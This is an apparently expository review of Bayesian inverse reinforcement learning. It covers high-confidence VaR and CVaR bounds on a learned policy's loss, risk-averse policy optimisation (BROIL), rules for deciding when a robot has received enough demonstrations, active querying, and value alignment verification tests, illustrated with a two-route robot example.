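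With too few samples, even the largest is not an upper bound on ν at the required confidence, because all N independent samples fall below ν with probability αᴺ. Reaching 95% confidence takes at least 59 samples for α = 0.95 and 299 for α = 0.99.

### Results in the grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in 200 random 9 × 9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrain features, whose rewards were unknown. A move went in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and runs could begin in any of nine cells. For each grid, they drew a random true reward and generated 100-step demonstrations from its optimal policy. With γ = 0.9, later steps would change a feature count by less than 0.0003, so leaving them out has almost no effect.

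One set of tests used policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. The table gives the average 95% confidence bound for 1, 5 and 9 demonstrations, and the share of trials in which the bound was at least as large as the true EVD.

| Method | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Bound held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at level 0.95 | 0.937 | 0.253 | 0.133 | 98% |
| VaR at level 0.99 | 1.143 | 0.294 | 0.154 | 100% |
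| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

Syed and Schapire's older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the 0.937 that the VaR method reached with one. However, their guarantee holds for any true weights and needs no prior, while the VaR bound leaves out rewards that the posterior makes improbable.

The feature-count bound ‖μ* − μ(π)‖∞, estimated from the recorded paths, was also much looser than the VaR bounds. To test whether the results depended on the evaluated policy, Brown and Niekum replaced the optimal policy's action with a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, every bound except the VaR at level 0.99 became less reliable as the number of wrong actions increased. With nine demonstrations, the VaR bounds still held more than 95% of the time for a policy that was wrong in over three-quarters of the cells.

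### Ranking three drivers

Brown and Niekum used the bound to rank existing policies in a simulated driving task. The car traveled faster than the surrounding traffic on a three-lane highway and could drive off the road on either side. The reward depended on the car's current lane and whether it was in a collision. The single demonstration was 100 steps of safe driving with random lane changes.

The "right-safe" policy avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. The "on-road" policy stays on the highway but ignores other cars, and the "nasty" policy tries to hit them. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, with the VaR at level 0.95.

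| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the only safe driver last. The demonstrator used all three lanes, so a policy that prefers the right lane has very different lane counts. Collisions occupy fewer time steps than driving in a lane does, so even a policy that causes many of them changes the counts less. The posterior also depends on which action the demonstrator chose in each state. Swerving around a car is strong evidence that collisions are bad, even if it hardly affects the feature counts.

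The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly, but with three policies a random order would be right one time in six. The bounds for a driver who never crashes and one who ignores other cars also differ by only 0.24. The test had no single true reward, so it checks the ranking but not whether 0.85 reliably limits the safe driver's loss.

### What does 95% confidence refer to?

In a 95% confidence bound on the VaR at level 0.95, the level α = 0.95 describes uncertainty about the reward and means that, under the posterior, the loss exceeds the VaR with probability at most 5%. The confidence 1 − δ = 0.95 describes the error from using a limited number of samples. Drawing more samples can reduce that error, but it can't correct a posterior based on wrong assumptions.

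If the true reward comes from the prior and the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with the assumed β, the true EVD is at or below the exact VaR in at least 95% of problems. The grid experiment nearly met these conditions. Brown and Niekum drew the true weights at random from the set over which their prior was uniform, and they used β = 100 for a demonstrator that made no mistakes. The 98% success rate is therefore good evidence that the calculation works, but little evidence of how well it works for demonstrators who behave differently.

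In a test of one such case, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were highly accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, the bounds often fell below the true loss, because a high β makes each mistake count as strong evidence about the reward.

In the robot example, this can happen after a single demonstration. With β = 50 and equal prior probabilities, seeing the short route once raises the probability of A to about 0.997. The VaR of the short route is then 0 at both 0.95 and 0.99. If the demonstrator chose that route by mistake and C is the true reward, the robot loses 0.7695 even though the bound is zero. Drawing more samples would not help. A similar problem arises when the model cannot represent the true reward, and no value of β can fix that.

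Brown and Niekum also removed duplicate state-action pairs from the data before computing the posterior, because they found the likelihood sensitive to pairs that appear much more often than others. This can lose information when a demonstrator makes mistakes. If the demonstrator takes one action 80 times in a state and another 20 times, each counts once after the duplicates are removed.

In the two-route example with β = 1, removing the duplicate demonstration changes the posterior over A, B and C from about (0.58, 0.29, 0.13) to (0.46, 0.32, 0.22). The flatter posterior gives a more cautious assessment of the short route, but if the demonstrator is noisy, removing duplicates can also make an occasional error look as common as the usual choice.

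### Correlated samples

The binomial calculation assumes independent samples, but MCMC moves from one reward to a nearby one, so consecutive samples tend to have similar losses. Brown and Niekum ran MCMC for 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100, and kept every 20th reward after that. This leaves 495 samples, and the bound at level 0.99 is the second-largest of their losses.

Keeping only every 20th reward reduces the correlation but may not remove it. Suppose that 1,000 correlated samples contain as much information about the quantile as 100 independent ones. The standard deviation of K then rises from about 6.9 to 21.8, and the confidence of the 961st value drops from 94% to a little under 70%. To reach 95%, we would have to report about the 987th value.

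A worse problem arises when the posterior has separate peaks, as Ramachandran and Amir expect in inverse reinforcement learning. A walk that takes small steps may never leave the area around one peak. If it stays near A, every sampled loss of the short route is zero or close to it, and the sorted list doesn't include the losses under B or C. Running several walks from distant starting points can reveal this, but they may all agree and still have missed a peak.

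### What does a quantile leave out?

Even with a perfect posterior, the VaR does not depend on how bad the losses beyond it are. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level α does depend on them, because it is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of the probability. For the robot, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the measures are as follows:

| Measure of loss | Short route | Long route | Smaller loss |
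|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.112 | 0.400 | Short |
| VaR at 0.90 | 0.117 | 0.666 | Short |
| VaR at 0.95 | 0.7695 | 0.666 | Long |
| CVaR at 0.90 | 0.7695 | 0.666 | Long |

The short route loses 0.117 or less with probability exactly 0.9, so its VaR at 0.90 is 0.117. The worst tenth of the probability is all C, so the CVaR at the same level is 0.7695. If the loss under C were ten times larger, the CVaR would be too, but the VaR would still be 0.117.

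The VaR can also jump after a small change in the probabilities. The example's posterior comes from rounding 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13. With the unrounded numbers, C has a probability above 0.1, and the VaR at 0.90 rises from 0.117 to 0.7695. A confidence bound is likely to make the same jump even with the rounded posterior. With 1,000 samples, Brown and Niekum's formula selects the 916th smallest loss, while C usually accounts for about the 100 largest. In about 19 batches out of 20, the reported bound is therefore 0.7695, although the exact VaR is 0.117. The bound is too high, which is the safer direction for an error.

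For discrete losses such as these, we need a definition of CVaR that handles a candidate lying partly inside the worst share. Written for losses, it is

CVaR_α = min over σ of { σ + E[max(0, EVD − σ)] / (1 − α) }

At level 0.80, the worst fifth of the probability consists of all of C and a third of B. Setting σ = 0.117 gives 0.117 + 0.1 × 0.6525 / 0.2 ≈ 0.443, the average of 0.117 and 0.7695.

Whether CVaR averages the left or right tail of a distribution depends on which values are bad. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to returns, where small values are bad, so it averages the left tail. For EVD, large values are bad, so the average is over the right tail.

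### Choosing a policy with a small tail

Brown and Niekum then improved a policy by *hill climbing*. They started with the best policy for the reward that made the demonstrations most likely. At each step, they tried changing the action in each state, one state at a time, and kept the change that most reduced the VaR at level 0.99. They stopped when no single change reduced it further.

One example used a small grid with white and red cells. A single demonstration showed that red was worse than white, but not how much worse. The robot also had to reach the goal from a second starting cell. The initial policy treated red as only slightly worse, whereas the improved policy avoided red cells.

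Hill climbing can reuse the stored optimal values, but it still has to evaluate many policies, because a 9 × 9 grid with four actions allows 243 single changes to a policy. It can also get stuck when an improvement requires changing the actions in two states at once. Because it considers only one action per state, it would choose the long route for the robot, which has a VaR at 0.95 of 0.666. Taking the short route with probability 0.46 reduces the VaR to 0.357.

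The VaR is also hard to minimise, even with better methods. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) cites a proof that finding the policy with the best VaR in an MDP with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Part of the difficulty is that the VaR isn't convex. Suppose two policies each lose 1 under a different reward, and each of those rewards has probability 0.08. Both policies have a VaR at 0.90 of zero. A policy that picks between them with a coin toss loses 0.5 with probability 0.16, so its VaR at 0.90 is 0.5. Mixing the policies this way reduces the CVaR from 0.8 to 0.5.

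Because CVaR is convex, Brown and colleagues can minimise it efficiently. Their method, BROIL, describes a policy by its *occupancies*, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The occupancies must satisfy one linear equation per state, which balances visits into the state against visits out of it. The return under each sampled reward is linear in the occupancies. With the definition of CVaR above, this makes the problem a linear program, so a standard solver can find the best policy. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is that action's share of the state's total occupancy.

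BROIL combines the average with the tail. For losses, it minimises

λ E[loss] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[loss]

where λ = 1 gives the best policy for the mean reward and λ = 0 considers only the tail. For the robot at level 0.90, with EVD as the loss, the best policy takes the short route with probability 0.46 if λ is below about 0.73 and always takes it if λ is higher. The lower setting gives the same policy as minimax regret, because the worst tenth of the probability happens to be a single candidate.

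Changing the level α has a more gradual effect. If the robot minimises CVaR alone, it always takes the short route when α is below about 0.43. It takes the short route with probability 0.85 when α is between 0.43 and 0.78, and with probability 0.46 when α is above 0.78. CVaR therefore lies between the average and the worst case, and the user has to choose how close it is to each by setting α.

### Three benchmarks for BROIL

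In their experiments, Brown and colleagues used the raw return (the *robust objective*) and the shortfall relative to the demonstrator (*baseline regret*) rather than EVD. EVD would fit into the same linear program, since the optimal value under each sampled reward is a constant that the program can subtract. The choice of benchmark greatly changes the robot's policy at level 0.90 with λ = 0 if the demonstrator always takes the short route.

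| Return compared with | Probability of taking the short route |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.66 |
| The demonstrator's return | 1 |
| The optimal return | 0.46 |

The short route can't lose anything relative to the demonstrator, while the long route loses 0.666 if A is true. The robot would leave the demonstrated route only if the probability of A fell below about 1.5%, assuming B still had a probability of at least 0.1. This is reasonable if people already trust the demonstrator. But a baseline regret of zero doesn't limit the EVD.

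*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that baseline regret doesn't always lead to imitation. If the posterior assigns high probability to some states being bad, a low-risk policy can avoid them more often than an imperfect demonstrator did, while still imitating where the weights are uncertain. Instead of a linear program, the paper uses policy gradients, which improve a policy through repeated small adjustments. It also considers *entropic risk*, which averages an exponential of the loss, giving large losses extra weight. Unlike CVaR, entropic risk has a gradient everywhere.

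Brown and colleagues ran one experiment on a machine whose parts are expensive to replace. Not replacing them usually costs little but can cost a great deal, and the possible cost grows as the machine ages. They sampled 2,000 rewards from a prior, without any demonstrations, and used α = 0.99. With λ = 1, the policy never replaced the parts. With λ = 0, it always replaced them in the oldest of four states and sometimes did so in the middle two. Small reductions in average return produced large improvements in the tail.

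In another experiment, a demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones, but the demonstration did not cover the top-right part of the grid. From there, the best policy for the mean reward took a shortcut through red cells. With α = 0.95 and λ = 0, the baseline regret objective produced a policy that avoided red cells entirely, while the robust objective allowed a shortcut through one red cell because white cells might also have low reward.

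BROIL did better than MaxEnt and LPAL (a worst-case method by Syed and others) on both average return and tail performance. Brown and colleagues measured both under the same posterior that BROIL had used to choose its policies. BROIL with λ = 0 has the best possible CVaR under that posterior by construction, so the comparison shows how much worse the other methods do if the posterior is right. It doesn't test how the policies perform if the posterior is wrong.

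### Recent work on the tail of the loss

Sampling from the posterior remains difficult in large problems, and faster approximations can distort the tail. In their 2026 work on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Chan and van der Schaar that ties the reward posterior to a single estimated Q-function. The method leaves out uncertainty about the best policy, so its posterior is much too narrow. A VaR or CVaR calculated from it could be far too low, and the error would not be visible in the sorted list of losses.

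Bajgar and colleagues model the uncertainty about all the Q-values jointly, including their correlations. The correlations matter because EVD depends on differences between Q-values. If all the Q-values in a state might be higher or lower by the same amount, that uncertainty cancels and shouldn't widen the distribution of losses. However, they approximate both the joint distribution and the largest Q-value in each state as Gaussian, which may be good near the average and poor in the tail. They mention a transformation that could represent skewed or heavy-tailed distributions. They also compare their posterior in small grids with samples from ValueWalk, an accurate but slower MCMC method.

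Other researchers have studied tail losses for agents that observe rewards as they act. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* places a posterior on both the transition probabilities and the reward, and applies CVaR to the resulting values. A bound from demonstrations could also account for uncertain transitions by sampling a transition function along with each reward. The policy would then have to be evaluated separately for each sample, because its feature counts would vary between samples.

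In *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026) address the dependence on a prior by studying the CVaR of the regret that a learning algorithm accumulates over K episodes, under the prior that is worst for that algorithm. They use CVaR because two algorithms can have similar average regret but very different losses on rare occasions. Part of their analysis relies on an existing algorithm that doesn't use a prior and has a high-probability guarantee for every MDP in the class. This guarantee is possible because the agent can try actions and see the rewards. A learner with only demonstrations never observes a reward, so it has no comparable way to correct a bad prior.

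In their 2025 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues use a quantile as a target. The learner looks for a policy whose return is within ε of the optimum with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Equivalently, the VaR of the policy's EVD at level 1 − δ must be at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the short route meets this condition for δ = 0.1 but not for δ = 0.05, in which case the robot would need to ask for more evidence or choose another policy.

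## When is the loss low enough for a learner to stop asking?

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) let a robot, rather than its teacher, decide when it has had enough demonstrations. The robot asks for more until a high-confidence bound on its own loss falls to a threshold ε that the teacher chose in advance. They call this point *demonstration sufficiency*.

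### Choosing the threshold

A threshold in raw reward units means little, because EVD depends on the scale chosen for the reward. With a threshold of ε = 0.7, the long route's loss under reward A is low enough if ‖w‖₁ = 1 (0.666) but too high if ‖w‖₂ = 1 (0.924).

A stopping threshold is easy to choose when the loss has a physical unit. In their work on risk-aware active learning, Brown and colleagues taught a robot where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. They measured the loss as the distance between the robot's placement and the best placement under a sampled reward, so the person setting the table can say how many centimetres of error are acceptable.

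For tasks without such a unit, Trinh and colleagues divide the EVD by that of a policy that picks every action with equal probability, which cancels the reward's scale:

nEVD(π, R) = (V*_R − V^π_R) / (V*_R − V^rand_R)

Normalised EVD is 0 for an optimal policy and 1 for the random policy, so a policy that scores 0.3 loses 30% as much value as the random policy.

In the two-route example, the random policy is the coin toss, which gives these scores:

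| Evaluated policy | nEVD under A | nEVD under B | nEVD under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Long route | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The coin toss picks the wrong route half the time, so the wrong route always loses twice as much as the coin toss. Relative to the coin toss, taking the short route is therefore as bad under B, where the routes are nearly tied, as under C, where the loss is more than six times as large.

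Whether the threshold is raw or normalised affects how long the robot keeps asking. Suppose the three candidates start out equally likely, β = 1, and the demonstrator takes the short route every time. With a raw threshold of 0.2 and α = 0.95, the robot can stop after four demonstrations, because the probability of C is then about 0.04 and the loss under B would be only 0.117. With any normalised threshold below 2, the combined probability of B and C must fall to 0.05, which takes nine demonstrations.

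In other tasks, normalising can make a serious loss look small. Suppose the start cell also has a path into a pit, worth −9 under every candidate. The random policy now takes that path a third of the time, and its EVD under C rises from 0.38475 to about 3.23. The short route still loses 0.7695, but its normalised EVD falls from 2 to 0.24. A threshold of 0.3 is therefore lenient in tasks where acting at random is disastrous, as in most driving.

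A policy worse than random has a normalised EVD above 1. In their 2026 work on variational inference, Bajgar and colleagues scaled returns in 100 small grids so that the random policy scored 0 and the optimal policy scored 100. On this scale, the normalised EVD is 1 − score/100. Policies from their method averaged 70.8, which is a normalised EVD of about 0.29. Policies from Chan and van der Schaar's earlier method averaged −22.2, which is a normalised EVD of about 1.22.

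If all policies have the same value under some reward, normalised EVD is zero divided by zero. For the two routes, this happens when paving carries about 34.5% of the penalty. Near that point, the wrong route scores 2 even though it loses almost nothing, and a tiny error in a computed value can change the score a lot. A program that samples thousands of rewards needs a rule for near-ties, such as counting the loss as zero when the random policy's EVD is negligible.

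### Percentages of other values

Brown and colleagues had suggested dividing the EVD by the optimal value, so that 5% would mean a return within 5% of the best possible. This fails when the optimal value is negative. Under C, the short route's ratio would be 0.7695 / (−0.0855) = −9, which is below any positive threshold. The robot would therefore stop asking, even though its policy's value is ten times as negative as the optimal value.

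When a trusted policy already exists, Trinh and colleagues offer *percentage improvement over a baseline* as an alternative:

(V^π_R − V^base_R) / V^base_R

The robot stops when it is confident that the improvement exceeds a threshold, such as 20%. This requires a lower bound on the improvement, so the robot uses the (1 − α)-quantile of the sampled improvements.

The measure divides by the baseline's value, so it is undefined when that value is zero and has the wrong sign when it is negative. If C is true and the baseline is the short route, switching to the long route raises the value from −0.855 to −0.0855, but the formula gives −90%. Taking the absolute value of the denominator would correct the sign, but adding 1 to the reward in every state would still reduce the measured improvement from 90% to about 8%, even though it doesn't change which policies are preferred.

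A good baseline can also make the required improvement impossible to reach. If all values are positive and the baseline achieves 90% of the optimal value, no policy can improve on it by more than about 11%, so a robot that must improve on it by 20% before it stops asking would never stop.

### The stopping rule

Trinh and colleagues define sufficiency as a condition on the posterior. The robot has enough demonstrations D when

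P(nEVD(π, R) ≤ ε | D) ≥ α

Requiring the loss (the normalised EVD) to be at most ε with probability at least α is the same as requiring its VaR at level α to be at most ε. The VaR is the smallest number that the loss is at or below with probability at least α. So if the loss is at most ε with probability at least α, the VaR can't be larger than ε. Conversely, if the VaR is at most ε, the loss is at most ε with probability at least α, because it is at most the VaR with at least that probability.

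After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior, samples new rewards from it and plans a policy for the most probable reward. It then calculates the policy's normalised EVD under every sample and applies Brown and Niekum's high-confidence bound on the VaR. With 1,000 samples, α = 0.95 and 95% confidence, the robot stops if at least 961 of these losses are no larger than ε.

### Testing the rule

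Trinh and colleagues tested the rule in four simulated tasks. Two had a finite set of states, one on a grid with four kinds of terrain and the other on a looping road with traffic and off-road strips. The other two, Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, had continuous states. Lunar Lander involves landing a spacecraft, and Lavaworld involves guiding a robot smoothly to a goal without crossing a pit of lava. The simulated demonstrator gave an optimal action in a random state in the finite tasks, and an optimal trajectory from a random state in the continuous ones. They set α to 0.95 and used thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5.

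As far as they knew, nobody had studied this stopping problem before, so they adapted two rules from supervised learning for comparison. The *convergence* rule stops when the robot's policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The *validation-set* rule holds back some demonstrations, such as every fifth, and stops when the robot's policy matches all of them.

F1 measures each rule's accuracy. It is 1 for a perfect rule and is lowered both by stopping when the true loss is above ε and by failing to stop when the true loss is below it. In the grid and driving tasks, the EVD rule had an F1 score near 1 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the validation-set rule. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the EVD rule in those tasks, with a median difference of 12%, but had a much lower F1 score. A policy can stay the same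 because several demonstrations in a row contained the same information. In the continuous tasks, the EVD rule needed fewer demonstrations than either alternative. Over all the tasks, the EVD rule was significantly more accurate than the convergence rule, but its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the validation-set rule.

The older worst-case guarantees would be impractical as stopping rules. On average over a set of grids, Abbeel and Ng's bound would require about 65,000 demonstrations for a threshold of 0.5 and 1.6 million for a threshold of 0.1.

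The rule for improvement over a baseline was also accurate. In the grid and driving tasks, F1 fell from 1.00 at a 20% threshold to 0.95 at 60%, mostly because the robot underestimated policies that were already good enough. In the continuous tasks, F1 was 0.99 throughout.

The next test deliberately included suboptimal demonstrations. Overall accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, but the rate of false stops reached 5% when about 20% were. The number of demonstrations the robot requested showed no clear trend as the noise increased, so the robot did not make up for a worse teacher by asking for more evidence. We would expect this if its assumed β stays fixed.

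Eleven people then taught the robot the grid and driving tasks, once under each rule, without knowing which rule was in use. The normalised threshold was 0.3. At the end of each round, they saw the robot's policy and rated from 1 to 5 how well it matched what they had intended.

| Result | EVD rule | Convergence | Validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, share of states needed | 22% | 45% | 64% |
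| Grid, average rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving, share of states needed | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving, average rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

People had to give far fewer demonstrations, and this reduction was statistically significant. The differences in ratings were not significant, and there was no sign that people liked the result less, but with 11 participants the study could easily have missed a real difference.

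The robot needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from these people than from the simulated demonstrator at the same threshold, even though 14% of the participants' grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. The driving demonstrations were judged under reward functions that the participants had written themselves. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose informative states, whereas the simulation picked them at random.

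### Checking after every demonstration

The robot stops the first time its bound passes, so one unlucky batch of samples can end the teaching too early. At each check, there is up to a 5% chance that the bound falls below the true VaR. If the true VaR stayed just above ε for 20 checks with independent samples, the chance of at least one false pass could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The algorithm of Trinh and colleagues uses the same confidence level at every check and does not correct for repeated checks.

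Correcting for repeated checks would make the test only slightly stricter. A robot that expects at most 20 checks can allow an error of 0.25% at each one, which keeps the total below 5%. With 1,000 samples, it would use the 969th smallest loss instead of the 961st. Leaving the correction out also does limited harm, because a false pass is likely only when the true VaR is very close to ε. If the posterior probability of an acceptable loss is 0.94 instead of the required 0.95, the chance that at least 961 of 1,000 samples pass is about 0.2%.

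Frequent checks also give a misleading run of demonstrations more chances to satisfy the rule, and drawing more samples does not help with this. Suppose C is true and the demonstrator follows the softmax rule with β = 1. The robot computes its posterior exactly and uses the raw threshold of 0.2. Four short-route demonstrations in a row would make it stop and take the short route. This has a probability of about 1%, which would be the whole risk if the robot checked only once, after four demonstrations. Checking after every demonstration raises the total risk to about 4.4%, because the robot can also stop wrongly later, for example after five short-route demonstrations and one long-route one.

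The robot stops only when the posterior probability of an excessive loss is at most 5%. If the posterior is correct, then over many problems with rewards drawn from the prior, the loss is excessive in at most 5% of its stops, however often the robot checks.

The limit for one particular reward is weaker. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance that the true reward's posterior probability ever falls to 0.05 is at most 0.05 divided by its prior probability. C had a prior probability of one-third, so the limit is 15%. For a true reward with a prior probability of 0.05 or less, the inequality gives no guarantee. Someone with unusual preferences therefore has a weaker guarantee than someone whose preferences had a high prior probability.

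Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive a confidence region for the reward weights that needs no prior. With probability 1 − δ, it contains the true weights at every check after a warm-up period, so checking more often does not weaken the guarantee. The region must be slightly wider to cover all the checks, but the extra width grows only logarithmically with the number of demonstrations. The length of the warm-up depends on the unknown reward, so in their experiments they set it to a third of the total budget.

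### Asking where the loss could be largest

In *active* inverse reinforcement learning, the robot chooses the states in which it requests help, because demonstrations it didn't request may repeat what it has already learned.

Brown and colleagues' ActiveVaR method uses the single-state version of EVD. For each state s, the robot samples rewards from the posterior, calculates how much its current policy would lose under each one when starting from s, and finds the VaR of these losses. It asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR, updates the posterior and repeats. It stops when the highest VaR is below ε. This is stricter than a bound averaged over starting states, because the robot keeps asking while any state's VaR is at least ε.

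An older approach, from Lopes and colleagues in 2009, selects the state where the demonstrator's action is most uncertain, as measured by *entropy*, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. In an example grid from Brown and colleagues, blue cells are unavoidable from every state on the right-hand side. The entropy method uses its second query on a state there, next to a blue cell. ActiveVaR selects a state next to a yellow cell, which the robot could avoid. Every policy starting on the right-hand side incurs the unknown penalty for blue, so that penalty cancels in the EVD.

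A robot that uses entropy to choose its questions can also fail to learn anything. In their 2025 work on active learning, Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" cell that the agent can never leave. All actions there are equally good, so a softmax demonstrator picks among them at random, and the action entropy stays at its maximum however much the robot has learned. A 2023 method that chooses starting states by the action entropy along the expected trajectory selected the jail every time. The EVD of any policy starting in the jail is zero, so a robot looking for large losses has no reason to ask about it.

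*Information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the reward after hearing the answer, is a better measure of what a question could teach. A learner that uses it won't ask about the jail, because the answer would not change the posterior, but it may still favour questions whose answers have no effect on the policy. If the robot knows that lava is worse than water, it doesn't need to know how much worse unless that could change its route.

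Brown and colleagues compared ActiveVaR with ARC, an earlier method by Cui and Niekum that picks the trajectory with the highest information gain. In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, the robot showed a short trajectory, and the simulated teacher marked which parts were good and which were bad. ARC reduced the loss more per question, but it took about 866 seconds to choose each one, compared with 0.01 seconds for ActiveVaR. Few teachers would wait 14 minutes between questions, though ARC might still be the better choice if answers were very hard to get and the robot could plan its questions overnight.

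ActiveVaR was only a little better than random questions in these grids, probably because nearly every state was informative. In a grid where few states were informative, random questions required 3.45 times more demonstrations than ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01. Trinh and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they combined ActiveVaR with their stopping rules. The robot needed about 13% fewer states in the grid and driving tasks, with no loss of accuracy.

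They used raw EVD to choose questions and normalised EVD to decide when to stop, reasoning that normalising is unnecessary when only comparing states. However, the two measures can rank states differently. Suppose two rewards are equally likely, and the random policy loses 10 under the first and 1 under the second. The robot's policy loses 1 from state X under the first reward, 0.5 from state Y under the second, and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.95, raw EVD is higher for X (1 against 0.5), so the robot would ask about X, but normalised EVD is higher for Y (0.5 against 0.1). A robot that chooses questions by raw EVD and stops by normalised EVD may therefore ask questions that do little to help it stop.

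### Finding the decision behind the loss

A large loss from one state may come from a decision the robot makes later. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two states in a row. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other −2. In the second, the amounts are 10 and −10. The robot knows the amounts but not which action earns which.

With γ = 0.9, choosing wrongly in both states loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state, while choosing wrongly in the second loses 20. ActiveVaR therefore queries the first state. If runs are equally likely to start in either state, a clear answer about the first state reduces the average EVD from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a clear answer about the second would have reduced it to 1.

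Bajgar and colleagues suggest replacing the EVD from a state with the action loss in that state, V*(s) − Q*(s, a), which doesn't count later mistakes. The action loss here is 4 in the first state and 20 in the second, so the robot would ask about the second.

Their own method, PAC-EIG, also uses action losses. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the guarantee that the loss is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. For every state and alternative action, the method classifies the robot's action as at least as good as the alternative, worse by less than ε(1 − γ), or worse by at least ε(1 − γ). It then chooses the starting state from which a demonstration should give the most information about these classes. A robot whose action loss is below ε(1 − γ) at every step has a total loss below ε, by the performance difference identity.

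They prove that if no policy yet meets the guarantee, some question will provide at least a certain amount of information. Since the initial uncertainty is finite, the robot must eventually find a policy that meets it. The resulting upper bound on the expected number of questions is very loose. For 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion.

The experiments needed far fewer questions. In 10 × 10 grids with only two possible starting states, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each action loss by how often the policy visits the state reached zero true loss and met the guarantee at ε = δ = 0.1 within 50 questions. ActiveVaR, unweighted PAC-EIG and a method that sought information about the reward all did worse. In 8 × 8 grids where runs could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. The weighting helps most when the policy rarely visits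 most states, because mistakes in those states hardly affect its EVD.

All of these methods need a posterior that represents the robot's uncertainty well. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) tested different approximations to the posterior in small grids, choosing questions by information gain. The robot learned almost as quickly with their own approximation as with accurate MCMC samples, but it stopped improving after about ten questions with Chan and van der Schaar's overconfident posterior. Bajgar and colleagues also used their approximation with ActiveVaR in Lunar Lander, where MCMC is impractical, and the robot learned much faster than with random questions.

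### Choosing an environment instead of a state

Changing the friction of a surface or moving an obstacle often costs a robotics lab less than another demonstration. Villin and colleagues therefore let the learner choose the environment in which the expert demonstrates. They look for a reward whose optimal policies have a small worst-case loss over a set of environments. Their loss has the same form as EVD, but each value includes a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the softmax policy optimal.

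The bound on the loss in each environment is the remaining error in the reward weights multiplied by a measure of how much the learner could still learn from that environment. After the warm-up, the learner requests a demonstration in the environment where this bound is largest. The worst-case loss then falls roughly in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, so halving it takes about twice as many demonstrations, compared with four times as many under the older feature-count guarantees. The improvement depends on the softmax assumption, under which a small error in the weights changes the policy only slightly and the loss grows with the square of the error.

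In a set of 100 random mazes, a learner that chose actively without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The active learner often picked mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert who wanders evenly around such a maze shows that no reachable cell is better than another. But if a new environment depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the old ones could reveal, part of the loss remains no matter which demonstrations the learner requests or how many.

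### Testing a policy that already exists

Sometimes a robot has already finished learning, perhaps from someone else, and its new user only wants to know whether its loss is small enough. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare this check to a driving test. They call a policy *ε-value aligned* if its EVD under the human's reward is at most ε in every state. The goal is to find the shortest test that limits the chance of both passing a misaligned robot and failing an aligned one.

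The easiest case is a human who knows their own reward weights and a robot that can report its weights and acts optimally for them. The human doesn't have to compute the robot's policy. For each state, they subtract the feature counts of every inferior action from those of a best action, and check that the robot's weights give each difference a positive value. If the human has reward C, the two-route problem needs only one check:

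1.71 × (paving weight) − 0.9 × (gravel weight) > 0

A robot with reward B scores 0.117 and passes, because it will take the long route even though its weights differ from the human's. A robot with reward A scores −0.666 and fails.

If the robot can't report its weights, the tester can ask which of two trajectories it prefers. In a small island grid, two such questions were enough to verify any robot that acts optimally for its own reward. These tests rely on the robot acting in line with its answers. Watching the robot's actions avoids that assumption but can't prove exact alignment, because a policy that sometimes acts at random may choose differently the next time.

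Most people can't write down their reward, so Brown and colleagues also built tests from a person's preferences between driving trajectories. They estimated the reward from those preferences and kept only the pairs whose values differed by at least ε. This only approximates ε-value alignment, because small disagreements left out of the test can add up over a long drive. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every robot in the evaluation correctly, one of them using only six of the original 100 questions. A pilot test built from real people's preferences was 72% accurate, which is far too low for approving a car.

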